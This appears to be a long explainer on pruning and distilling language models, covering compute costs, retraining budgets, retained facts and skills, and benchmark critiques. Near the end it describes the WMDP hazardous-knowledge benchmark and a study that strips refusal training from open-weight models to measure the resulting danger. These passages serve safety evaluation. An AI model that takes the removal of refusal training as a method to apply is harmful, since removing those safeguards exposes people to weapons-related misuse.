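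The compute for a very large teacher can offset nearly all of the saving from using fewer training tokens. Training an 8B student with Llama 3.1 405B as its teacher would take about 18 times as much compute per token as ordinary training of an 8B model, so a 40-fold saving in tokens would become about a 2-fold saving in compute. Mixture-of-experts teachers such as Qwen3-Next need much less compute for their size, because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

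If a developer stores the teacher's output, as Baidu did, the teacher has to process the text only once, however many students learn from it.

The extra computation matters for Baidu's comparison of the two training losses, which gave almost equal average scores for the same number of tokens. Yuan and colleagues' teacher has about eight times as many active parameters as the student, so each distilled token took nearly four times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ordinary loss therefore did considerably better per unit of computation on that model, which had already recovered from pruning. Soon after pruning, though, distillation seems to be worth the extra computation.

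### NVIDIA's test at equal compute

Comparisons between finished models mix the method with differences in data and date. Muralidharan and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, in which they trained several versions of a 4B model:

| Starting parameters | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.23 | 26.24 |
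| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.85 | 24.57 |
| Pruned from 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Pruned from retrained 8B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.04 | 42.45 |

NVIDIA treats every run except the one with 400 billion tokens as equal in compute. Giving the distilled models a third fewer tokens is not enough to equalize the number of operations, since training on 100 billion tokens with distillation should take as many operations as ordinary training on about 224 billion. NVIDIA may have measured processor time instead, and the teacher's share of that could be smaller because making predictions is simpler than training.

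The result still holds, because the 400-billion-token run used nearly twice as much computing as the distilled runs, even on the stricter count, but scored only 26.24 on MMLU. It also scored lower than every pruned model on HellaSwag.

We can't tell from this test how many tokens a from-scratch model would need to catch up. Both randomly initialized models stayed close to chance, so they had barely begun to learn what MMLU measures. MiniCPM, a similar-sized model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 53.5 after training from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens. MMLU scores can evidently rise a lot between 400 billion and a trillion tokens of training, though MiniCPM's developers used different data and methods.

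The best result, 42.45, also took more computing than the table shows. Making the intermediate 8B model took another 94 billion distilled tokens, or about 0.8 × 10²² operations by the same estimate, compared with about 0.6 × 10²² for the 4B stage. The two-step route therefore more than doubles the computing. That makes sense for NVIDIA, which wanted to release an 8B model anyway, but someone who wants only the 4B model would do a lot of extra computing to gain less than five points.

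### Who pays for the parent

NVIDIA reports a much smaller saving for a whole family of models than for one small model. Muralidharan and colleagues give the cost of a training step, in units of 10¹⁷ operations, as 4.4 for the 15B model, 2.5 for the 8B and 1.2 for the 4B. They assume that all three would train for the same number of steps, so the step costs can stand in for the full costs:

```
all three from scratch:          4.4 + 2.5    + 1.2     =  8.1
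15B from scratch, others pruned: 4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40  =  4.5

saving:                          8.1 / 4.5              =  1.8 times
```

The 15B parent makes up more than half of the 8.1, and pruning doesn't reduce it. Even if the two smaller models needed no training, the saving would be only 8.1 / 4.4, or 1.84 times. NVIDIA already gets almost all of that saving, so a better pruning method would barely change the total.

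NVIDIA's calculation also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. Including it raises the compute needed for each small model, but the saving across the whole model family only falls to a factor of about 1.77.

The result changes completely with who needs the parent. The table uses the same units and includes the teacher:

| What the developer wants | From scratch | By pruning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
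| All three sizes | 8.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 times cheaper |
| The 8B and 4B, with no other use for the parent | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 times dearer |
| The 8B alone, with no other use for the parent | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 times dearer |
| The 8B and 4B, when the parent already exists | 3.7 | 0.17 | 22 times cheaper |
| The 8B alone, when the parent already exists | 2.5 | 0.10 | 25 times cheaper |

Meta had already paid to train Llama 3.1 8B when NVIDIA pruned it, so the last two rows apply to NVIDIA. They also apply to anyone else who starts from an open-weight model, which is why a university group could afford to make Sheared-LLaMA. The question of whether to count the parent model's training also arises for laws that set thresholds by training compute.

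Research on distillation without pruning has found similar results. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) presents formulas that predict a student's quality from how a developer divides computing between teacher and student. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing, which is greater for larger students. If the developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better.

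Xia and colleagues address the objection that Sheared-LLaMA's total should include the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2. They point to TinyLlama, a 1.1B model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. That is more than Llama 2 and Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B used together, yet TinyLlama averaged 50.0 on the eleven tests, compared with 51.0 for Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B. Xia and colleagues call this strong evidence that pruning may be intrinsically more efficient.

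Their argument holds for tokens but not for computing power. Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion parameters and TinyLlama has 1.1 billion. At 6 operations per parameter per training token, training Llama 2 7B took about 8 × 10²² operations, and pruning and retraining added less than 1% to that. Training TinyLlama took about 2 × 10²². Including Llama 2's training, the pruned model took about four times as much computation as TinyLlama. This matters little to someone who can download Llama 2, but it is a serious objection to the claim that pruning is more efficient in itself.

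### Does longer training from scratch catch up?

A pruned model starts out much better than one trained from scratch, so its advantage is largest when training is short. The advantage might disappear if the from-scratch model trained for long enough, and two Princeton groups have studied this possibility in different ways.

In an early experiment, Xia and colleagues pruned Pythia 410M to 160 million parameters and retrained it on Pythia's own training data, which is public. After 10 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 43.51 on their tests. Pythia 160M, trained from scratch on the same data, averaged 43.56 after 300 billion tokens, 30 times as many. After 33 billion tokens, the pruned model reached 45.78.

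Sheared LLaMA also tests giving the extra training to an existing from-scratch model instead of a pruned one. Pythia 160M was better at first, but the pruned model learned faster and overtook it. The same thing happened with INCITE-Base-3B, whose shape Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B copies. INCITE's scores levelled off while the pruned model's kept rising.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge they may have chosen a poor learning rate for INCITE, which could explain part of its plateau. They also expect the advantage to shrink when the small model is already nearly as good as the parent.

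In 2026, Xu and colleagues ran a much larger version of the test. They trained 4.5B-parameter models on 10 billion to 500 billion tokens, starting from either random parameters or a pruned Llama 3.1 8B. All the models were trained on ordinary next-token prediction, without a teacher. The table gives the width-pruned models' loss on held-out text of the kind they were trained on (lower is better).

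| Training tokens | From scratch | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.11 | 2.55 | 0.56 |
| 30 billion | 2.80 | 2.47 | 0.33 |
| 50 billion | 2.70 | 2.39 | 0.31 |
| 250 billion | 2.46 | 2.36 | 0.10 |
| 500 billion | 2.44 | 2.35 | 0.09 |

The from-scratch model needed about 250 billion tokens to reach the loss that the pruned model reached with 30 billion, an 8-fold saving. The pruned model at 50 billion tokens was better than the from-scratch model at 500 billion, a saving of more than 10-fold. The experiment did not run long enough to show how much more. The depth-pruned model needed 50 billion tokens to match the from-scratch model at about 250 billion, a 5-fold saving.

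These ratios are lower than most of the published claims, and they are probably better evidence because the two models in each pair have the same shape and the same training text. The comparisons did not use distillation, which would presumably have helped the pruned models.

The gap shrank quickly up to 250 billion tokens and then almost stopped shrinking. When Xu and colleagues doubled the from-scratch model's training tokens from 250 billion to 500 billion, it improved by only 0.02, so closing the rest of the gap might take a very long run. Commercial developers do train for that long, but nobody has run this comparison at 15 trillion tokens.

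### Counting the parent's tokens

Xu and colleagues then charged the parent's training to the pruned model. Because Meta's 15 trillion tokens were far beyond their budget, they trained their own 8B parent on 200 billion tokens, pruned it and retrained the result on 50 billion. The from-scratch model had all 250 billion tokens to itself. These are the average scores on eight tests for the structured pruning methods:

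| Pruning method | 200 billion for the parent, 50 billion after pruning | 250 billion from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's depth pruning | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| NVIDIA's width pruning | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| FLAP | 66.5 | 65.1 |

FLAP scores a channel by how much its values vary and by the size of the weights that use it. Xu and colleagues conclude that a longer run from scratch overtakes structured pruning. Their results support this for NVIDIA's two methods, but Sheared-LLaMA and FLAP stayed slightly ahead of the longer run. They trained each model with only one ordering of the text, and several of these differences are about a point, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

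The two routes tie on tokens, but the pruning route took about 1.6 times as many operations because the parent's 200 billion tokens went through 8 billion parameters instead of 4.5 billion. With the same amount of computing, the from-scratch model could have trained on about 400 billion tokens. Pruning therefore looks like the worse choice in this experiment for someone who also has to pay to train the parent.

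Xu and colleagues list the absence of distillation among the limits of their study and say that adding it could narrow or close the gap. They also tested only one kind of parent, which had far less training than a commercial model. A parent that has learned more should have more to pass on, although it would also cost more.

### The size of the cut

A harsher cut leaves less of the parent to build on. Xu and colleagues compared pruned and from-scratch models with 50 billion training tokens each at four sizes. The numbers are how many points the pruned model gained on average over the from-scratch one:

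| Approximate size after pruning | Depth pruning | Width pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 2 billion | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.2 | +5.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the advantage nearly vanishes at the highest pruning ratio. That is true for depth pruning, where the smallest model keeps only 2 of the parent's 32 layers, which seems too few to preserve much. Width pruning still gave a gain of about five points at the same size. It is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a very small model, and it may still save a good deal of training.

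It is less clear whether the parent should be as large as possible. A rough calculation by Xia and colleagues favours a smaller parent. Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 285 per parameter. If every parameter holds an equal share of what the model learned, 1.3 billion of them hold what it learned from about 370 billion tokens. A 13B model trained on the same number of tokens has only about 154 per parameter, so 1.3 billion of its parameters would hold what it learned from about 200 billion.

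They call the calculation a thought experiment and point out that pruning breaks its main assumption by deliberately keeping the most important parts. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect larger parent models to give greater benefits because larger models are easier to train. They did not test either idea by pruning several parent models to the same size.

### Costs outside the token counts

NVIDIA's search for the Minitron 8B shape adds 29% to the retraining tokens. If the candidates were trained with the same teacher, the search lowers the estimated saving in computing over Nemotron-3 8B from about 25-fold to 20-fold. Sheared-LLaMA's mask training used much less computing, about 4% of its total. Developers who choose a shape by hand avoid the search but still rely on experience from earlier runs, which no published token count includes.

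All these ratios also exclude post-training, which is no shorter for a derived model. NVIDIA trained its pruned base models on mathematics, code and instructions, then ran two rounds of preference training. During reinforcement learning, Mistral let its reasoning models write up to 80,000 tokens per answer because many attempts exceeded the earlier limit of 32,000.

After ordinary training on worked examples, the smallest Ministral model repeated itself and sometimes never stopped writing, so Mistral used a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, as a teacher at that stage. None of these developers reports how much compute post-training used, but its share of the total must grow as general training uses less.

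### Predicting how much retraining is enough

Developers would like to know how many tokens to use before they start. Researchers have long had such a formula for models trained from scratch, called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model from DeepMind:

```
loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b
```

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. In the formula, each further token reduces the loss by less than the one before.

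*P² Law* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) fits a similar law to the loss of pruned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The law predicts the loss after retraining from the parent's size, the parent's loss before pruning, the share of parameters removed and the number of retraining tokens. Chen and colleagues report that it also works for larger parents, larger cuts and longer runs than the ones they used to fit it. If so, a developer could fit the law to a few short runs and then decide whether a run ten times longer would be worth the money.

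*CAST* (2025) studies how many tokens a sparsely pruned model needs to fully recover its parent's loss. It fits a separate curve for each of three parents, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Because each curve covers one model, the term for the number of parameters is constant, leaving the number of retraining tokens as the only variable.

Parent models with more training tokens per parameter needed much more retraining, and the relationship looked roughly linear. Llama 2 7B has about 285 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B has nearly 1,900. The evidence is thin, since it covers only three models and the full recovery points are predicted from the curves. But it makes sense that a model trained on more tokens per parameter would lose more when parameters are removed and take longer to recover.

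If the same holds for structured pruning, parents with more training would need more retraining tokens after pruning, but the ratio saved would stay about the same. Published retraining budgets have risen in roughly this way. The Princeton group used 50 billion tokens in 2023, and NVIDIA used 94 billion and then 380 billion in 2024. In 2026, Baidu used 1.4 trillion across its three cuts, and Mistral used 1 to 3 trillion. Budgets for training from scratch rose over the same period, from 1 trillion for OpenLLaMA to 36 trillion for Qwen 3.

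The growth in training tokens has not been steady. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 lists up to 9 trillion tokens in 2024, while NVIDIA used only 110 billion for Nemotron Elastic in 2025. Developers may also be using more tokens to compete with the best small models, not because their pruned models need them.

Retraining a derived model can itself now take a lot of compute. If retraining the 14B Ministral model took 1 trillion tokens, with its 24B teacher running alongside, it would have used about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B from scratch, but about 160 times the compute used to retrain Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B.

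## Does the smaller model keep the parent's facts, its skills, or both?

A derived model usually loses about as many facts as its smaller size would suggest. Its skills depend much more on how the developer retrains it. Mistral's 3B model answers about a quarter fewer trivia questions correctly than its 24B parent, yet it solves more competition mathematics problems. One of NVIDIA's pruned Llama models instead kept most of its academic knowledge but lost half of its score in school arithmetic.

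### Why facts take up space

A fact here is something a model can know only by having stored it, such as the year a town was founded. A skill is a procedure that works on new inputs, such as adding two numbers or writing a loop. Many tests mix the two. For example, a physics question may need both a remembered constant and some algebra.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that facts have a minimum size. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no choices can pick out one option from 512. Li cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3B model can store at most 6 billion bits and a 24B model 48 billion, and both also need parameters for grammar and skills.

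A skill doesn't need more parameters to solve more problems. The method for adding 12 and 9 also works for 4,871 and 356, so a model needs to learn it only once. With better training, a model can also learn the same method using fewer parameters, but no training lets it work out a town's founding year from general principles.

This argument gives an upper limit on how much a model can store, but a small model trained from scratch may store much less. It might have seen rare facts too few times to learn them, which would leave capacity unused. A derived model could therefore hold more facts than is typical for its size without exceeding the limit, but measurements are needed to show whether it does.

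### Ministral 3 and its parent

*Ministral 3* gives scores on the same tests for the 24B parent and the three base models derived from it. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four answer choices, and MathVista contains math problems that include an image.

| Test | 24B parent | 14B | 8B | 3B | 3B score as a share of the parent's |
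|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
| Natural Questions | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 92% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |
| MathVista | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 45% |

Scores on the two tests of plain recall fall at every step. Even the mildest cut, from 24B to 14B, lowered each by more than four points, while the score for short programs did not change. The shares of the parent's score kept on MMLU and GPQA Diamond are overstated, because a model that guesses gets about 25% on both. Counting only the points above 25, the 3B model keeps about 82% of the parent's MMLU score and 74% of its GPQA Diamond score.

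The 3B model has an eighth of the parent's parameters but keeps three-quarters of its trivia score, probably because some facts are far more common than others. The capital of France comes up thousands of times in training for a model of any size, and larger models mainly add rarer facts. Trivia questions are mostly about things that people have heard of, so a trivia score probably understates how many obscure facts the smaller model has lost.

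The smaller models score higher than the parent on MATH at every size, so the retraining must have added some of that skill. It may have come from Mistral's post-trained teacher, which helped with mathematics and code but hardly at all with recall. One would expect this pattern if the student can learn a procedure from a teacher but has little spare room for the teacher's facts.

MathVista, which is mostly a test of skill, is the exception. The 3B model scored less than half as high as its parent on it. All the models use the same image-processing network, so the loss must come from the language part or from the small connecting layer that Mistral trained afresh for each model.

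### Against other models of the same size

Shrinking a model is expected to reduce its recall, so a better comparison is with models of similar size that their developers trained from scratch. Mistral tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 with its own software and identical settings.

| Base model | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.9 | 67.6 |
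| Qwen 3 14B | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Ministral scores higher on trivia than Qwen 3 at each size, but lower than Gemma 3. Pruning a 24B parent therefore appears to add four to six points when Ministral is compared with Qwen, but to lower the score when it is compared with Gemma. Gemma 3 12B scores within half a point of Mistral's 24B parent, and Gemma 3 4B matches Qwen 3 8B with half the parameters.

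Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B differ by 11 points, more than Ministral differs from either of them. This is presumably because Google and Alibaba trained on different amounts of encyclopedic material, mathematics and code. Gemma's weak mathematics and strong recall fit that explanation. Any effect of pruning on stored facts is therefore small compared with the effect of the choice of training text, and three derived models are too few to separate the two.

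Ministral's recall falls a little more slowly with size than that of the other families. For each tenfold reduction in parameters, Ministral loses about 23 points (from 14B to 3B), while Qwen loses about 32 (14B to 4B) and Gemma about 31 (12B to 4B). That might be a small benefit of starting from a large parent, but each rate is based on only two or three models.

For Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, the nearest equivalent is MMLU, which tests a mix of knowledge and reasoning. The model scored barely above guessing, so it kept almost none of Llama 2 7B's above-chance performance on that test.

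### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

It is hard to predict a model's factual recall from its size by comparing models one pair at a time. In April 2026, Li published a test for making this prediction, and later revised it. The test has 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Most of the harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers.

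Li set the tiers using six models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and the last tier holds the questions that none could answer. For example, the first tier includes the capital of Norway, the third includes the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the fifth includes the year Eliot, Maine, was founded. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these were usually ambiguous.

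A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

```
expected score = 24.2 + 15.9 x log10(parameters in billions)

  3B:    24.2 + 15.9 x 0.48  =  31.8
 30B:    24.2 + 15.9 x 1.48  =  47.7
300B:    24.2 + 15.9 x 2.48  =  63.6
```

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15.9 points to a model's score, so halving its size lowers the score by about 4.8. Size accounts for about 91% of the variation in scores. Li can also use this relationship to estimate a model's size from its score, but the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, which is equivalent to about 8 points in score either way.

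For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in recall, while the number of parameters used for each token accounted for 41%. Removing experts to cut a model from 480 billion parameters to 246 billion might not change how many it uses per token, but the line fitted to total parameters predicts a loss of about 4.6 points of recall.

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he estimated that scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.33. He compared this with the Densing Law, a claim that the capability a developer can fit into each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

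On other tests, models of a fixed size did improve over time:

| Test | Gain per month at fixed size, in points | Open-weight models compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.99 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 25 |
| MMLU | 0.58 | 30 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 0.09 | 93 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 | 10 |

The tests that need the most reasoning improved fastest, which supports the distinction between facts and skills. MMLU scores rose by 0.58 points a month, so a model gains about 7 points just by being a year newer. NVIDIA's derived models can therefore beat older rivals of the same size on MMLU without having stored more facts.

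Li detected no gain, but there could still be one. The top of Li's range, 0.33 points a month, is about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain by growing 80% larger. Few of the models in the sample were pruned, so the flat trend is also weak evidence about pruning in particular.

### What critics found

The first version of the test drew attention because Li used it to estimate the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

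The first error was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but his code then raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. A model with 5% of a tier right and 95% wrong should have scored −90 but received 0. Small models guess more often when they don't know the answer, so the error raised their scores the most and flattened the line.

The second problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC did not put much trust in the new figure either, and took the change as evidence that such estimates are unreliable.

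Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with AI agents and no outside review. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version drops 89 flawed questions and removes the penalty for wrong answers, so the scoring error can no longer occur.

The trend over time stayed flat in all of the critics' checks, with a monthly change of no more than 0.4 points in either direction. The critics compared models only within the same company or family, removed the models that Li had used to set the tiers, and scored the answers both with and without the error.

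The revised version is still inconsistent about NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B. In the text it is the worst outlier, with an estimated size seven times the true one, but in the full results table the estimate is 1.2 times the true size. The text and the table apparently come from different rounds of the analysis. Below, I use the table because its estimates agree with the published line.

 

### Where the pruned models fall

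A commenter on the critics' post asked whether a model distilled from a larger teacher would know more than its size suggests. Someone predicted in reply that it would not, because a small model has the same capacity however it learns, but nobody in the discussion tested this. Li's table of results allows a rough test because it includes four models that their developers made by pruning.

| Model | Parameters | Score expected for its size | Actual score | Difference |
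|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 25.6 | 23.6 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 32.2 | 31.8 | −0.4 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 9 billion | 39.4 | 34.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 49 billion | 51.1 | 46.1 | −5.0 |

All four models are at or below the line and within its 8-point margin. These results don't suggest that pruning a larger parent gives a model extra facts. The two Llama models are especially close to the line, although Meta retrained them on up to 9 trillion tokens with teachers as large as 70B.

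The sample also has a "ministral-3b" and a "ministral-8b", which score 4.7 and 7.3 points above the line. These are probably not the models Mistral cut from its 24B parent, because Mistral released an earlier pair with the same names in 2024, and the sample has no 14B model, which the newer family includes. If they were the cut models, they would be good evidence for the opposite view. Several other Mistral models, including the 24B Mistral Small, are also above the line, so the company's choice of training text may explain much of the difference.

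The tiers show which facts disappear. These are the percentages of questions that two parents and their descendants answered correctly:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (parent) | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (parent) | 98 | 99 | 84 | 71 | 30 |
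| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 98 | 99 | 69 | 36 | 16 |

The smaller models keep nearly all the most common facts. Llama 3.2 3B lost only two points in the first tier, which holds those facts, but it lost almost three-quarters of what its parent knew in the fourth, which holds rarer ones. A user would hardly notice the loss when asking about capital cities but would notice it often when asking about obscure museums.

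Super 49B's score fell much more than its size explains. The line predicts a drop of about 2.5 points between 70B and 49B, but the actual drop was 10.7. NVIDIA gave the model long post-training on reasoning, which may have displaced some facts or made the model less willing to answer. The scores alone can't separate these causes.

### Knowing less or guessing less

Li's revised scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. A model that refuses therefore looks as ignorant as one that answers wrongly, and a model that always guesses gains a few points by luck. The effect on scores can be large. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.1 when it answered directly and 77.3 when it reasoned first, with the same parameters. That 17-point difference is more than three times the largest shortfall among the four pruned models.

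AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, handles guessing differently. Its index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. Nemotron Nano 2 9B and Llama-Nemotron Super 49B both beat other models in their size class on this index, which might seem to show that they store more facts. An invented example with 100 questions shows why it doesn't:

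| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 25 | 65 | 10 | −40 |
| Cautious model | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |

The cautious model gives fewer correct answers but gets a much better index. On Li's test, the other model would come out ahead, 25 to 20.

The same two NVIDIA models do well on the index that rewards caution and badly on the test that doesn't, so caution probably explains at least part of both results. Nano 2 9B answered almost none of the questions in Li's three hardest tiers correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 4% to 7% of each tier correctly. Matching Mistral there would have raised Nano's overall score by about 2.4 points, a little under half of its shortfall. Nano also did worse than Mistral in the third and fourth tiers, so it may know less too.

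A better test would measure what a model has stored, whether or not it answers when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a question by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting how often the correct answer ranks higher. A model that declines to answer in conversation could still rank the right answer first. Applying this measure to a parent and its derived model could help show whether pruning removed a fact or later training only made the model less likely to state it.

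### When skills suffer more than facts

Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B Depth is the clearest case of a derived model losing a skill. It has half its parent's layers, and even after retraining it kept only 49% of the parent's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it kept 90% of the parent's score, or 84% if only the points above random guessing are counted.

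The width-pruned model scored slightly higher on MMLU than the depth-pruned one and kept much more of the parent's arithmetic ability. The two have almost the same number of feed-forward parameters, where researchers think models store most of their facts, but the width-pruned model has all 32 layers and the depth-pruned one has 16. Each step of a word problem depends on the one before, and a model with half as many layers has half as many chances to build on an intermediate result before it must produce the next token. This probably explains why halving the depth hurt arithmetic more than knowledge, although the experiment does not prove it.

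Lost skills may also be easier to restore than lost facts. Baidu gave its smallest model further ordinary training, mostly on mathematics and code, which greatly improved its performance on competition problems but barely changed its TriviaQA score. The training contained less general text, so it was not an equal test of both, but it shows that a developer can improve a model's skills without improving its recall of facts.

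Sheared-LLaMA gives some evidence from just after pruning. Xia and colleagues found that pruning hurt the model's predictions less on computer code than on general web text, so their retraining method gave the model more web text. Code follows strict rules about brackets, indentation and word order, which a model can learn as general patterns, while web pages are full of names, dates and places. The result fits the idea that patterns take up less space than facts, but it is about predicting the next token of a program, which is much easier than writing a program that works.

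Skills also depend on size to some extent. Mistral tested the reasoning versions of all three Ministral models on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA Diamond:

| Reasoning model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 73.7 | 66.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 78.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79.8 | 67.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 72.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 69.7 | 60.1 |

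Ministral lost 15% of its AIME score and 25% of its GPQA score between the 14B and 3B versions. AIME problems need careful reasoning but only school mathematics, while GPQA questions also need specialist knowledge of physics, chemistry or biology. The 3B model beat the larger Qwen model on AIME but scored almost seven points lower on GPQA.

Long reasoning can make up for some missing knowledge, because a model can derive a formula it has not stored. It helps less with arbitrary facts. In Li's sample, reasoning before answering added about 2 points on average over 30 pairs of results. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in the most obscure tier, where the model presumably had not stored the answers.

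## Does a derived model know more hazardous material than its size predicts?

A derived model probably doesn't know more hazardous material than its size predicts, though the evidence is thin. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B appear to be the only derived models with published scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, and both score a little below the expected score for from-scratch models their size. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that isolates the effect of derivation, so this conclusion comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

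The comparison needs a baseline, which a researcher can get by fitting a line to the scores of from-scratch models of many sizes:

```
expected score = a + b x log10(parameters in billions)
excess         = derived model's score - expected score
```

Models trained from scratch vary around the trend line fitted to them, so a derived model's excess over that line is meaningful only if it is larger than the usual scatter.

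### The WMDP test

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The questions fall into three parts:

| Part | Questions | Subjects | Margin of error near a score of 50% |
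|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | Dual-use virology, past bioweapons, modifying viruses, access to pathogens | ±2.5 points |
| Cyber | 2,225 | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the stages of an attack | ±2 points |
| Chemistry | 412 | Obtaining, making, purifying, moving and deploying chemical weapons | ±5 points |

The margins of error reflect only the number of questions. They are widest for chemistry, where a three-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

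Academics and consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a language model, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers could not publish the most dangerous facts, so they asked about closely related knowledge, such as an earlier step in the same research or one component of a larger weapon. Experts then removed anything they considered sensitive.

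That leaves open whether the published questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. They gave both sets to two chat models, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, before and after training them to forget hazardous material. Each time, the model scored about the same on both sets. This supports WMDP as a proxy in biology, but the test covered only two models and no chemistry or cyber questions. The withheld questions were also multiple-choice and from the same project, so other kinds of task remain untested.

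According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. However, a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

The cyber part also depends less on memory than the other two. Nearly half of its questions (1,090) require interpreting program code or network traffic. This takes some stored knowledge but mostly skill at reading code, which retraining can improve. A derived model could therefore do unusually well on the cyber part without having kept any unusual facts from its parent.

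### Scores against size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured WMDP scores for chat models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they wanted to know how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes when someone removes its training to refuse harmful requests.

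Each model's answer to a WMDP question was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, so even a model that would normally refuse could be scored. A separate test measured refusals with 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. One language model wrote the requests, and another judged whether each response complied.

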